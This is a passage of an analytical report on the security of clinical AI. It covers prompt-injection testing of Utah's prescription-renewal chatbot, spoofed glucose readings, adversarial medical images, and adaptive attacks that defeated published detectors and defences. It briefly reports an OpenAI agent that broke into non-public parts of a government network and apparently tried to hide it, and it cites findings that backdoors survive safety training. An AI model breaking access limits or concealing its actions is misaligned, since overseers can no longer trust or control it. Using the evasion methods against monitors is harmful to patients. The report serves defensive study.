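The safeguards that don't depend on the model work well against the first harm but do little to prevent the second. To decide whether a drug still suits the patient, the system has to interpret what the patient types, because it has little other information. According to a policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the pharmacy database records what pharmacies dispensed but does not reliably include blood tests, new diagnoses or a note from a hospital doctor who stopped the drug last month.

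Patients can lie to human doctors too, and few people would want to trick a system into renewing the wrong blood pressure tablet. Pavelle doubts that there is "a large black market for statins". Manipulation is more likely to come from patients who want to keep taking a drug despite its side effects, or from someone with access to a relative's account. Mindgard's test cannot show whether the renewal system shares the public chatbot's weakness. If it does, such a person might persuade it to ignore a warning sign that should send the case to a doctor.

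The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) calls the existence of a separate system reassuring but not conclusive, which seems right. Outside testers could get much closer to a conclusion by using accounts on the renewal site and fictional patients. They would try to obtain a drug that isn't on the list, a higher dose, and a renewal that a careful doctor would refuse. The last attempt is the most likely to succeed.

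About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged the Mindgard report on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and concluded that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That may well be true, but attackers are not typical users, so the state's assessment does not settle how well the safeguards work against them.

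### The doctors' objections and the first results

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members, eight doctors and three physician assistants, signed a letter urging Utah to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill is a clinical decision and that someone should check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The state refused the next day. It replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch.

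National doctors' organisations sided with the board. The American Medical Association's chief executive said that removing doctors from clinical decisions puts patients at risk, and in June its members adopted a policy that AI should assist and not decide autonomously, according to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. These organisations have an interest in keeping work for doctors, as The Next Web notes, but that does not make their arguments wrong.

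The College's main argument concerns the results from the first five months, which the state published in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* give the figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

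| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | About 65.5 | About 6.5, where the doctor wanted more information |
| Pass to a doctor (28) | About 19 | About 9, where the doctor thought the AI too cautious |

The published summary also reports that at least one of two doctors approved the AI's renewal in 97% of cases, up from 91% for the first doctor alone. Counting approval by either doctor can only raise the figure. To measure agreement fairly, a second doctor would also have to re-examine renewals that the first had approved, because the second might object to some of them. The reviewers were Doctronic's own employees, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

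The College objected that agreement rates do not establish safety on their own. They establish even less about security because, like validation studies, they describe ordinary patients. An earlier test that Doctronic showed to regulators has the same limitation. Its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but those cases were not renewals, and nobody was trying to mislead the model.

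Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where it was too cautious. Responding to the results this way could weaken security, because passing doubtful cases to a doctor is also one of the few safeguards against a manipulative patient. A company that tuned the system only on honest requests would not learn how much it had weakened that safeguard.

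The criticism led to changes in the pilot. In its May memo, the state's AI office proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It wanted the system to ask about bleeding before renewing blood thinners, and it wanted recent blood tests on file for some drugs. The blood test proposal seems inconsistent with the same memo's statement that the list already excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The office also asked Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that one drug was removed, the liability terms were made clearer, and about 40 new pilot proposals were awaiting evaluation.

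In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, and the AI office had set up a joint working group with the board. A month earlier, Doctronic had said it expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Accounts of the later phases differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, while the state's April letter simply requires review after each prescription. The Next Web puts the share reviewed in the third phase at 5% to 10%. At 10%, a person who obtained ten improper renewals would have a 65% chance that a doctor looked at one or more of them:

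1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

At 5%, the chance is 40%. Either way, the doctor would see most of the improper renewals only if suspicion fell on the first.

### Insulin doses and a Bluetooth link

Testing one part on its own may exaggerate the danger in Utah, where other parts can block an attack, but it can understate the danger in connected medical devices. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues studied 20 of the 521 AI-enabled devices that the FDA then listed. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), they argue that flaws that look minor separately can be serious together.

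The main example is a system for managing diabetes, built around the commercial app Dreamed Advisor Pro. A glucose meter sends readings to the patient's phone by Bluetooth, the phone forwards them to a model on a remote server, and the model's predictions determine the recommended dose of insulin. The app either displays the dose or sends it to a pump. An attacker exploits a known Bluetooth weakness to change the readings on their way to the phone, which can work even if the pump and the server are both secure.

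A textbook formula for correcting high blood sugar, with invented figures, shows how much harm this could do:

dose = (reading − target) / drop per unit of insulin

Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 50. The true level is 90, so the patient needs no correction. If the attacker changes the reading to 250, the formula gives 2.8 units, enough to lower glucose by 140, which could be fatal. The formula contains no machine learning, so a more robust model would not by itself prevent the overdose.

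A model or its software can reject implausible glucose readings, such as a sudden jump from 90 to 250. But an attacker who used another flaw to see the patient's meals and insulin doses could choose false readings that fit them. Read-only access to a pump's data counts as a low risk for the pump alone, but Elnawawy and colleagues rate it as a high risk for the whole system. The app's maker may never assess this wider risk, because the meter, phone and pump come from other companies and each patient combines them differently.

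The company does not disclose the app's model, so the researchers attacked a published glucose predictor instead. Their experiment shows one way to attack this kind of system, but not how the commercial app would respond. For the other devices, they read the summaries that makers had filed with the FDA, identified the type of model and looked for published attacks on that type. Where a maker had not named the algorithm, they inferred it from the device's task. The result is a threat analysis of real products that is more specific than most, though the researchers say it identifies potential risks and does not prove any particular device vulnerable.

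The study also helps explain why such an attack might go unnoticed. Patients' measurements vary so much that a wrong output can look like a correct one for an unusual patient, and some devices run in people's homes with no clinician present.

### Open servers and unapproved agents

Flaws in the systems that carry medical images are easier to count. Yaben and colleagues found 3,979 image servers that accepted connections from strangers in January 2026, and Mirsky and colleagues could read a scan in transit at the hospital where they planted their small computer. Both findings concern equipment in use, but neither shows whether a criminal has exploited the flaws. Security advisories, the notices that manufacturers and government agencies issue about product flaws, are good evidence of what an intruder could do to imaging software, but they don't reliably show how many hospitals intruders have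 entered.

AI agents create further openings for attackers. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72% of whom said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from their IT department. This is weak evidence, because Imprivata, the security company behind the survey, benefits if hospitals worry about the problem, and because the question covers everything from a harmless writing aid to an agent that can change medical orders. In the same survey, 28% of organisations already had agents in regular use and 44% were testing them. Experts also told Bettelheim that an outsider could take over a doctor's agent by prompt injection, but they were describing a possible attack rather than one that had occurred.

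The two incidents in the article involved no outside attacker. In Ontario in 2024, an Otter transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors through an old recurring invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. In mid-2026, according to a Cloud Security Alliance report that Bettelheim cites, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia broke into non-public parts of a government network, which held information on the country's universal health programme. The report says the agent also appeared to try to hide what it had done. Both incidents were failures of access control, and neither changed a diagnosis.

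### How to read the lack of known attacks

None of these cases is a confirmed malicious attack on a diagnostic model's predictions. But they are a few well-publicised events, not a count from incident databases, FDA recalls or adverse-event reports, so they don't rule one out. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such attack in 2019 either, but far fewer products were in use then.

Even a completely empty public record would be hard to interpret, because an attack has to pass several stages before the public hears of it:

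expected public cases = *N* × *s* × *t* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of attacks in a year, *s* the share in which someone notices a wrong answer, *t* the share of those that investigators trace to tampering, and *r* the share of those that anyone makes public. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 attacks and that the shares are 5%, 20% and 30%. The expected number of public cases is then 0.6, and if cases occur independently, the chance of seeing none in a year is about 55%. A year without public cases would therefore be only weak evidence that there had been no attacks rather than 200. If *s* were 50% instead, the expected number would be 6 and the chance of seeing none about 0.25%.

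The first possible explanation for the silence is that *N* is small because easier crimes pay better. This is the most convincing explanation for insurance fraud, given the recent prosecutions for simpler schemes. It is less convincing for language models, because Mindgard needed only a day and no special access, and billing fraud is no substitute for someone who wants a drug or wishes to hurt a relative. Fraud investigators could test the explanation by comparing the images behind suspect claims with the scanners' originals, especially where an insurer pays based on a model's reading. If they found only genuine images with false codes, attacks on images would probably be rare.

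Attacks may also happen without anyone recognising them. To reconstruct one, a hospital needs the image both as the scanner produced it and as the model received it, along with the model's version and answer. For a language model, it needs all the text the model read, including retrieved documents. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' draft, the AI platform deletes its copy of a scan after analysis. If someone altered the scan between the archive and the platform, the altered image would be deleted and the archive would still hold a clean one, so the wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

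A hospital could estimate *s* directly by having testers make harmless changes to a copy of its system and counting how many the staff report. If hospitals with complete records found many more real attacks than similar hospitals with incomplete records, poor visibility would explain much of the lack of reported attacks.

The last possibility is that people discover attacks and don't report them. A hospital that found one would face lawsuits and frightened patients, and the product's maker could lose customers. Mindgard's findings became public 39 days after it first contacted Doctronic, and only because Mindgard chose to publish them. A hospital has much less reason to publish. Comparing a confidential count by insurers or regulators with the public count would show how much goes unreported. A jump in reports after a new law required them would also show this.

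Attacks using altered scans seem most likely to go unreported because they are rare, though poor records make this hard to confirm. The lack of reports about medical chatbots and agents is weaker evidence that attacks on them are rare, because attacks through text take so little effort.

Utah could provide better evidence with little extra work. According to its status page, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but an attempt that the safeguards blocked would not count as one. Doctronic already runs a second AI system that monitors conversations for risky behaviour, and doctors review every renewal. If the company reported each month how many patients had tried to rewrite the chatbot's instructions, a count of zero would be some evidence that none had, because the company would have been looking for attempts.

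## Do the defences work? Trials of protection and detection

A hospital needs to know how often people try to mislead its clinical AI, and also whether its defences would stop them. Researchers have published many defences for image and language models, usually with good test results. These results are weak evidence if the testers used only attacks that predate the defence, because a real attacker can study the defence and design an attack that gets around it.

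A fair trial of a defence includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. The principle dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows its design.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image models from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defence makes the gradient useless to attacks like PGD, which then cannot find the adversarial examples even though they still exist.

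Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the model receives the image. Moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can get round this by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, then taking steps large enough to move the pixel past 0.55.

Adaptive testing soon became normal, but much of it was weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 newer defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the developers had run their own adaptive attacks, often reusing one designed for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences, usually with simpler attacks. The developers of 12 accepted the result, and those of the other did not reply.

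Defences for language models have also failed against new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 of these defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it is meant to work | Success of a fixed set of attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
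|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injected text | 2% | 96% |

In the automated version, a language model wrote attack texts, received a score for each, and revised the best ones. The team also tested four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks. The search got past three of them over 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded in every scenario.

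These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see a detector's confidence score, which a patient using a clinic's chatbot could not see. The tasks were also not clinical. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors block careless attackers. But a hospital should not treat a low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks as evidence of how a determined attacker would fare.

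### Training on attacked images

The best-established way to make an image model itself more robust is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y* ) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, E is the average over the training images, and no value of the change *δ* may exceed *ε*. The inner part searches for the change that makes the loss *L* largest, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those worst cases. With seven steps of PGD, each image needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing.

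Adversarial training also tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary images. In the simplified model used earlier to explain gradient attacks, 150,528 small weights let an attacker shift the score by about 3. Training against the attack shrinks those weights, including some that carry faint but real information, such as a slight change of texture across a lung, and the model loses that information.

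Medical results show both a benefit and a drawback. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites an experiment on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI in which a change of *ε* = 0.004 made most of the models' diagnoses wrong. The experiment then tried adversarial training, with attacked images making up half of each training batch.

| | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
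| Accuracy on unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| Largest gain under attack from adversarial training | 42.9 points | 35.7 points | 73.2 points |

The last row shows the largest gain for each type of image across all attack sizes. Even if all three gains had occurred at *ε* = 0.004, accuracy under attack would be 68.5% for CT, 59.6% for mammography and 79.6% for MRI, all below the accuracy on unaltered images. The protection also weakened as the changes to the images grew larger. The review concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance.

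In *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the loss of accuracy. Their method, ARFL, trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images and adds a term to the loss function that rewards features strongly correlated with the diagnosis. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women and repeated the work on 5,202 images from a public Chinese collection.

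| Training method | First collection, AUROC clean → attacked | Chinese collection, AUROC clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.692 → 0.588 | 0.649 → 0.415 |
| Attacked images only | 0.617 → 0.569 | 0.455 → 0.437 |
| Half and half | 0.657 → 0.596 | 0.678 → 0.663 |
| Half and half, with ARFL | 0.693 → 0.678 | 0.688 → 0.673 |

On the first collection, training only on attacked images made the model worse on clean images and no better on attacked ones. ARFL maintained the score on clean images and recovered most of the performance lost to the attack. On the Chinese collection, nearly all of the improvement came from training on a mix of clean and attacked images, and ARFL added little.

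However, the attack in these tests was extremely weak. Hao and colleagues trained with changes of up to 0.01 but tested with changes of up to 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of one step on the usual 256-level scale, so saving the image at that scale would erase the attack. They chose such small changes because they thought doctors would notice larger ones, but Bortsova and colleagues found changes of 1% of the full range subtle in several kinds of medical image. The experiment shows that ARFL can stabilise a fragile model, but not whether it would stop a serious attacker.

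The Pittsburgh group also trained models on mammograms that a generative network had altered to add or remove signs of cancer. Carey reports in *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* that routine adversarial training raised the AUROC on altered images from 0.461 to 0.999 but lowered it on clean images from 0.668 to 0.412, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers call this label leakage. It probably happens because the generator leaves faint traces and adds cancer only to images of healthy women. A model that learns to recognise the traces can work out the true label from them alone. A revised method that prevented this scored 0.637 on altered images and 0.630 on clean ones, a much weaker but far more believable result.

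### Detectors, and attacks that hide from them

A defender could leave the model unchanged and try to detect altered images before anyone acts on them. Ma, Niu and colleagues found this surprisingly easy in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019). They attacked retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images with four standard methods, including FGSM and PGD, then examined the models' features, the lists of numbers a network computes from an image before producing its answer.

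One detector measured how closely an image's features resembled those of genuine images with the same diagnosis. It separated attacked from genuine images with an AUROC above 0.99 in every test. Another detector, trained only on the one-step FGSM attack, caught the three stronger attacks perfectly. On everyday photographs, the best detectors of the time often had an AUROC below 0.80 against some of these attacks.

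Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the simplicity of medical images. The models' features for genuine scans lie close together, and the attacks pushed the features far outside that cluster. But none of the four attacks was designed to avoid the detector, and the researchers suggested that a better attack might produce features that look normal.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, built one. Their attack minimises two things at once:

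attack loss = loss for the diagnosis the attacker wants + *λ* × distance from normal features

The number *λ* sets the weight of hiding in the attack. To measure the distance, the researchers first recorded the features that genuine images with the target diagnosis produce at each layer of the network. The table shows their results for PGD on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, with each pixel changed by at most 1/256 of the range.

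| What the detector uses | Chest AUROC, ordinary → hidden attack | Eye AUROC, ordinary → hidden attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genuine images with similar features | 1.00 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.73 |
| Distance from the average genuine image | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| Geometry of the surrounding features | 1.00 → 0.49 | 1.00 → 0.73 |
| Support vector machine trained on known attacks | 1.00 → 0.06 | 1.00 → 0.23 |
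| Neural network trained on known attacks | 1.00 → 0.34 | 1.00 → 0.59 |

An AUROC of 0.00 means the detector rated every attacked X-ray as more normal than every genuine one. The defender could flag images that look too normal, but the attacker would then aim for an average normality score.

Hiding the attack made it less effective when the model's parameters were secret. In a test where the attacker knew only the network's design and could make larger changes, the hidden attack fooled one eye model 68.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for an ordinary attack. Most of the detectors still failed. The fragility that made medical attacks easy to spot also let the attacker disguise them. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), a later paper on the technique, attributes the failure to detectors that look only for outliers.

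In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested five defences that other researchers had published for medical images. For each defence, they first repeated the original test, then applied an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
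|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual features | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Average of several networks | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise remover | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to resist small changes | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training plus a detector | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training plus a detector | Retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

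The defence that combined adversarial training with a detector kept some accuracy, but far too little for clinical use. Averaging several networks looked strong in its original test but failed completely when Levy and colleagues attacked it. They calculated a one-step attack on each network separately, averaged the resulting changes, and added that average to the scan.

Levy and colleagues substituted other networks in two of the five defences, the averaged networks and the extra layers, because the published designs performed poorly on the available images even without an attack. The substitution weakens the verdict on those two defences, but not the general lesson about how the original tests were run.

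### A detector that supposedly cannot be evaded

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) proposed a much simpler detector. It adds a little random noise to an image and checks whether the model's answer changes. A genuine scan should give nearly the same answer with or without the noise. An attack relies on a precise pattern of tiny changes to the scan, so noise should disrupt it and move the answer back towards the correct one.

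The detector repeats this eight times and takes the median change. It raises an alarm if that change is more than twice the standard deviation normally seen in clean images. It was tested on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with three kinds of network and four kinds of attack. On average, it caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. At that rate, a department handling 10,000 clean scans would have about 300 false alarms.

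Those averages leave out images that the model had misclassified before any attack and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. Leaving out the failed attacks is reasonable because they do no harm. In the one test that counted all 624 chest X-rays, the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked images.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. They did not try one. Their argument is that noise destroys information, so an attack that survives it would be hard to make. That holds for attacks designed without noise in mind. An attacker who expects noise can add it during the calculation and use the average gradient over *n* noisy copies:

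(1/*n*) × [ ∇*L*(*x* + *η*₁) + ∇*L*(*x* + *η*₂) + … + ∇*L*(*x* + *ηₙ*) ]

Each *η* is a fresh sample of noise, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss for that copy. The resulting change works on most noisy copies instead of just one image. Tramèr and colleagues call this a standard technique.

The idea behind the detector had been tried and defeated before, in work its inventors do not cite. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used noise to detect 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, with false alarms on under 1% of genuine images. Later that year, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, defeated the method. Averaging over noisy copies cut detection from 99.9% to 48.8% at one noise level, with 5% false alarms. They then designed altered images whose scores, both with and without noise, matched those of genuine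 images, which cut detection to 2.2%.

Retraining did not protect the detector. Hosseini and colleagues trained a new version on the disguised images, and it detected 62.7% of them. When they attacked that version directly, the detection rate fell to 1.7%. A version trained over many rounds of attack and response reached only 2.9%.

The earlier tests used photographs, and the attacker knew what kind of noise to expect, so none of this proves that the radiology detector would fail. But attacks on medical models can survive noise, as Han and colleagues' altered heart tracing did. No experiment supports the claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack, and the closest experiments suggest it is wrong. Hosseini and colleagues released their code, so testing the claim would not take long.

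### Proofs of robustness

A defence can escape this cycle if its designer can prove that no attack up to a certain size will work. Researchers call this certified robustness. Randomised smoothing is one way to achieve it, and it uses noise differently from the detectors.

The smoothed model makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to every value in each copy, and runs an ordinary model on all of them. It reports the most common answer. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation *σ* and that, of two possible diagnoses, the model gives the more common one with probability *p*. A theorem then guarantees that the smoothed answer stays the same for any change with a total size below

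*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The theorem measures the total size of a change to an image by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The proof works because noise blurs the difference between two nearby images. If the ranges of noisy versions of the two images overlap heavily, any model must give similar answers on both.

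With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is

*R* = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

The attacks described earlier limited the change to each value. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of an image by 0.02, the total size is

0.02 × √150,528 ≈ 7.8.

That is more than 13 times the certified radius. When every value changes, the guarantee covers only changes of up to about 0.0015 per value. It doesn't cover a patch either, because turning a single value from black to white is a change of size 1.

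Increasing the noise enlarges the radius but soon makes the image useless. Certifying a radius of 7.8 with the same *p* would require a *σ* of about 3.3, more than three times the distance from black to white. Raising *p* helps very little, and proving that *p* is high takes many noisy copies of each scan. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99, the system needs about 690 copies, all with the same answer.

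A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change, so a wrong diagnosis can be certified too. Some changes larger than the certified radius are still hard to see, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack that exploits this against certified defences. The attack is consistent with the theorem, which covers only changes within the radius. Within that radius, smoothing protects even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which none of the tested detectors can do. It is therefore most useful where the realistic attacker can make only tiny changes.

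### Protection outside the model

Hospitals can also limit what an attacker can reach, or what a misled model can do.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures on images | Changes after the scanner signs the file | A patch on the lens, altered scanner software, a stolen key | Established cryptography, without a trial in a hospital |
| Records of where data and models came from | Material from unknown sources | An insider at a trusted source | Expert recommendation |
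| Comparison across several models | Some poisoning of a single model | Faults the models share | Untested proposal |
| Least privilege and fixed lists | Actions outside the permitted set | Harmful actions within it | The logic of the software, if it works as described |
| Human approval | Harm that the reviewer recognises | Convincing false advice or records | Mixed results from experiments with doctors |

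To sign an image, the scanner calculates a hash of the file and encrypts it with a private key that only the scanner holds. The AI platform decrypts the signature with the matching public key and compares the result with a hash it calculates from the file it received. If even one pixel has changed, the two hashes differ. Unlike the stored hash that Finlayson and colleagues proposed, a signature proves who made the hash, so an attacker who can edit the archive cannot simply replace both the image and its hash.

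Levy and colleagues point out that the DICOM standard already has a place for signatures and that some scanners can create them. A signature would have exposed the forged tumours that Mirsky and colleagues inserted, if the software had checked it before showing the scan. The signature should cover the patient's details as well as the pixels, or someone could attach a genuine scan to the wrong person. The platform must also check the signature before resizing or compressing the image, since those steps also change the hash.

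Their argument is less convincing where they call hospital imaging networks closed systems that encryption and updates can protect, because Yaben and colleagues found thousands of image servers open to the internet. Encryption also would not stop the dishonest dermatologist, who takes the photograph with their own camera.

For poisoned data, the comparable measure is a record of origin, or data lineage. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers record which systems supplied their training notes, from which dates, and what filters they applied. Hospitals should ask for the same information about any public model they install, which would make it harder to slip in an edited model file. A record of origin would not stop a hospital employee from poisoning images whose records are in order, but it would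 let the developer trace those images later and retrain without them.

Goh and colleagues also cite research from Anthropic in which backdoors survived standard safety training, so a hospital cannot count on further training to fix a compromised model. Goh and colleagues hope that tests of complex clinical reasoning will expose poisoned models. Such tests might reveal false information the model has learned if it affects many answers, but they would not reveal a backdoor if they don't contain its trigger.

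Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoning by comparing models. A hospital would run the current version of a radiology model alongside its earlier versions and other companies' products. Radiologists would review the cases where the models disagreed, looking for patterns in particular groups of patients. The paper's notes describe every version of the scheme as theoretical and unvalidated, with no estimate of its cost.

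Ordinary disagreement could easily bury the signal. If two models each misread 10% of scans, independently and with two possible answers, they disagree on 18%:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

In 1,000 scans, that is 180 disagreements. An attack that affects one patient in 1,000 adds about one more. Concentrating on one group of patients, as Abtahi and colleagues suggest, would help if the attacker had targeted that group. Comparing models also works only if they don't all fail together. Products from different companies may share a public foundation model or training collection, and Levy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an average of several networks to 0%. Bortsova and colleagues' results on transfer suggest that networks built by different companies on different patients should be harder to fool together. Researchers could test this by poisoning one model in such a group and counting how many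 scans radiologists had to review before they noticed.

For language models, the most dependable defences don't rely on the model to detect an attack. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent access only to the data and actions its task requires. An agent that drafts discharge letters doesn't need to search other patients' records, so the hospital can withhold that function. If an attacker gets the agent to try, the request fails. Doctronic's fixed list of drugs works on the same principle.

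Goh and colleagues combine such limits with user identification, caps on how often people can send requests, and filters for known attack patterns. The filters are the weakest part of the plan, since Nasr and colleagues beat every detector they tried. A filter that checks medical facts can also raise false alarms, as Alber and colleagues' version did.

Request limits may protect a model more than they appear to. One well-known automated attack queries the target model 512 times in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times. An account limited to 100 messages a day would need about seven years to send that many. The limit helps much less against an attacker who needs only a few tries or who prepares the attack on a public copy of the model.

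Human approval is the last barrier in most of these plans. In one of Goh and colleagues' examples, an assistant drafts discharge instructions and prepares medication changes, but a clinician must approve them before the medication list is updated. This prevents the agent from acting alone, but how well it protects against an attacker depends on what the clinician sees, because the doctors in Barrit and colleagues' experiment often followed harmful advice. The clinician would have a better chance of catching a harmful change if the screen showed the original medication list and the source of each proposed change as well as the assistant's draft.

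## What regulators require, and what they leave open

Makers of clinical AI choose which defences to build and how hard to test them, but the United States and the European Union both make security a condition of permission to sell a medical device. Their rules are fairly specific about networks, access and software updates, but much vaguer about attacks on the model itself.

### What US law requires

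The main US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code). It covers "cyber devices", which can connect to the internet, contain software that the maker validated, installed or authorised, and have technical features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a device with a USB or serial port as able to connect, even if the maker never intended it to. Almost any AI product that receives scans from a hospital network would qualify.

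A maker applying to sell a cyber device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The plan must cover coordinated disclosure, the handling of flaws that outsiders report. That process failed when automatic messages closed Mindgard's requests to Doctronic. The maker must also maintain processes that give "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". It must release fixes for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and for critical ones as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the product's commercial, open-source and other components.

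According to *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023), the rule took effect on 29 March 2023 and was to join the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist that October. The checklist lets the agency turn away an incomplete application without reviewing it. The rule applies to new applications, so it covers a device authorised earlier only if the maker applies to change the device. The FDA keeps its older safety powers over devices authorised before the rule.

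These duties fit ordinary software better than models. An SBOM helps a hospital that learns of a flaw in a common image-viewing library. But the statute mentions only software components, not training data or model parameters, so a maker might list the code that runs a public foundation model without saying where the parameters came from. The duty to release fixes can also be met only if a fix exists. A programmer can usually repair a faulty password check permanently, but Hosseini and colleagues defeated each retrained version of a detector with a new attack.

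### The FDA's security guidance

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how to meet these duties. The guidance is not binding, so "should" means a recommendation, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the February version as a minor revision to match new quality-management rules, so it probably differs little from the June 2025 version.

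The recommendations matter in practice because the FDA can refuse permission to sell a product. In one of the agency's examples, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed to protect it against a newly discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more test data and, if the data is inadequate, would probably reject the product.

The FDA recommends that makers write a threat model in which hospital networks are hostile and an attacker can alter, drop and replay the data that crosses them. Mirsky and colleagues' night-time penetration test in a radiology department supports that assumption. The FDA also recommends that makers consider whether common links such as Bluetooth need extra protection. The Bluetooth link is the weak point in Elnawawy and colleagues' insulin example.

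The agency asks makers to assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness. It does not ask for the probability of an attack, because it thinks this can't be estimated from past incidents or modelling. Its reasoning applies well to adversarial examples. An occasional fault may be tolerable if it happens by chance, but an attacker who learns its cause can trigger it every time.

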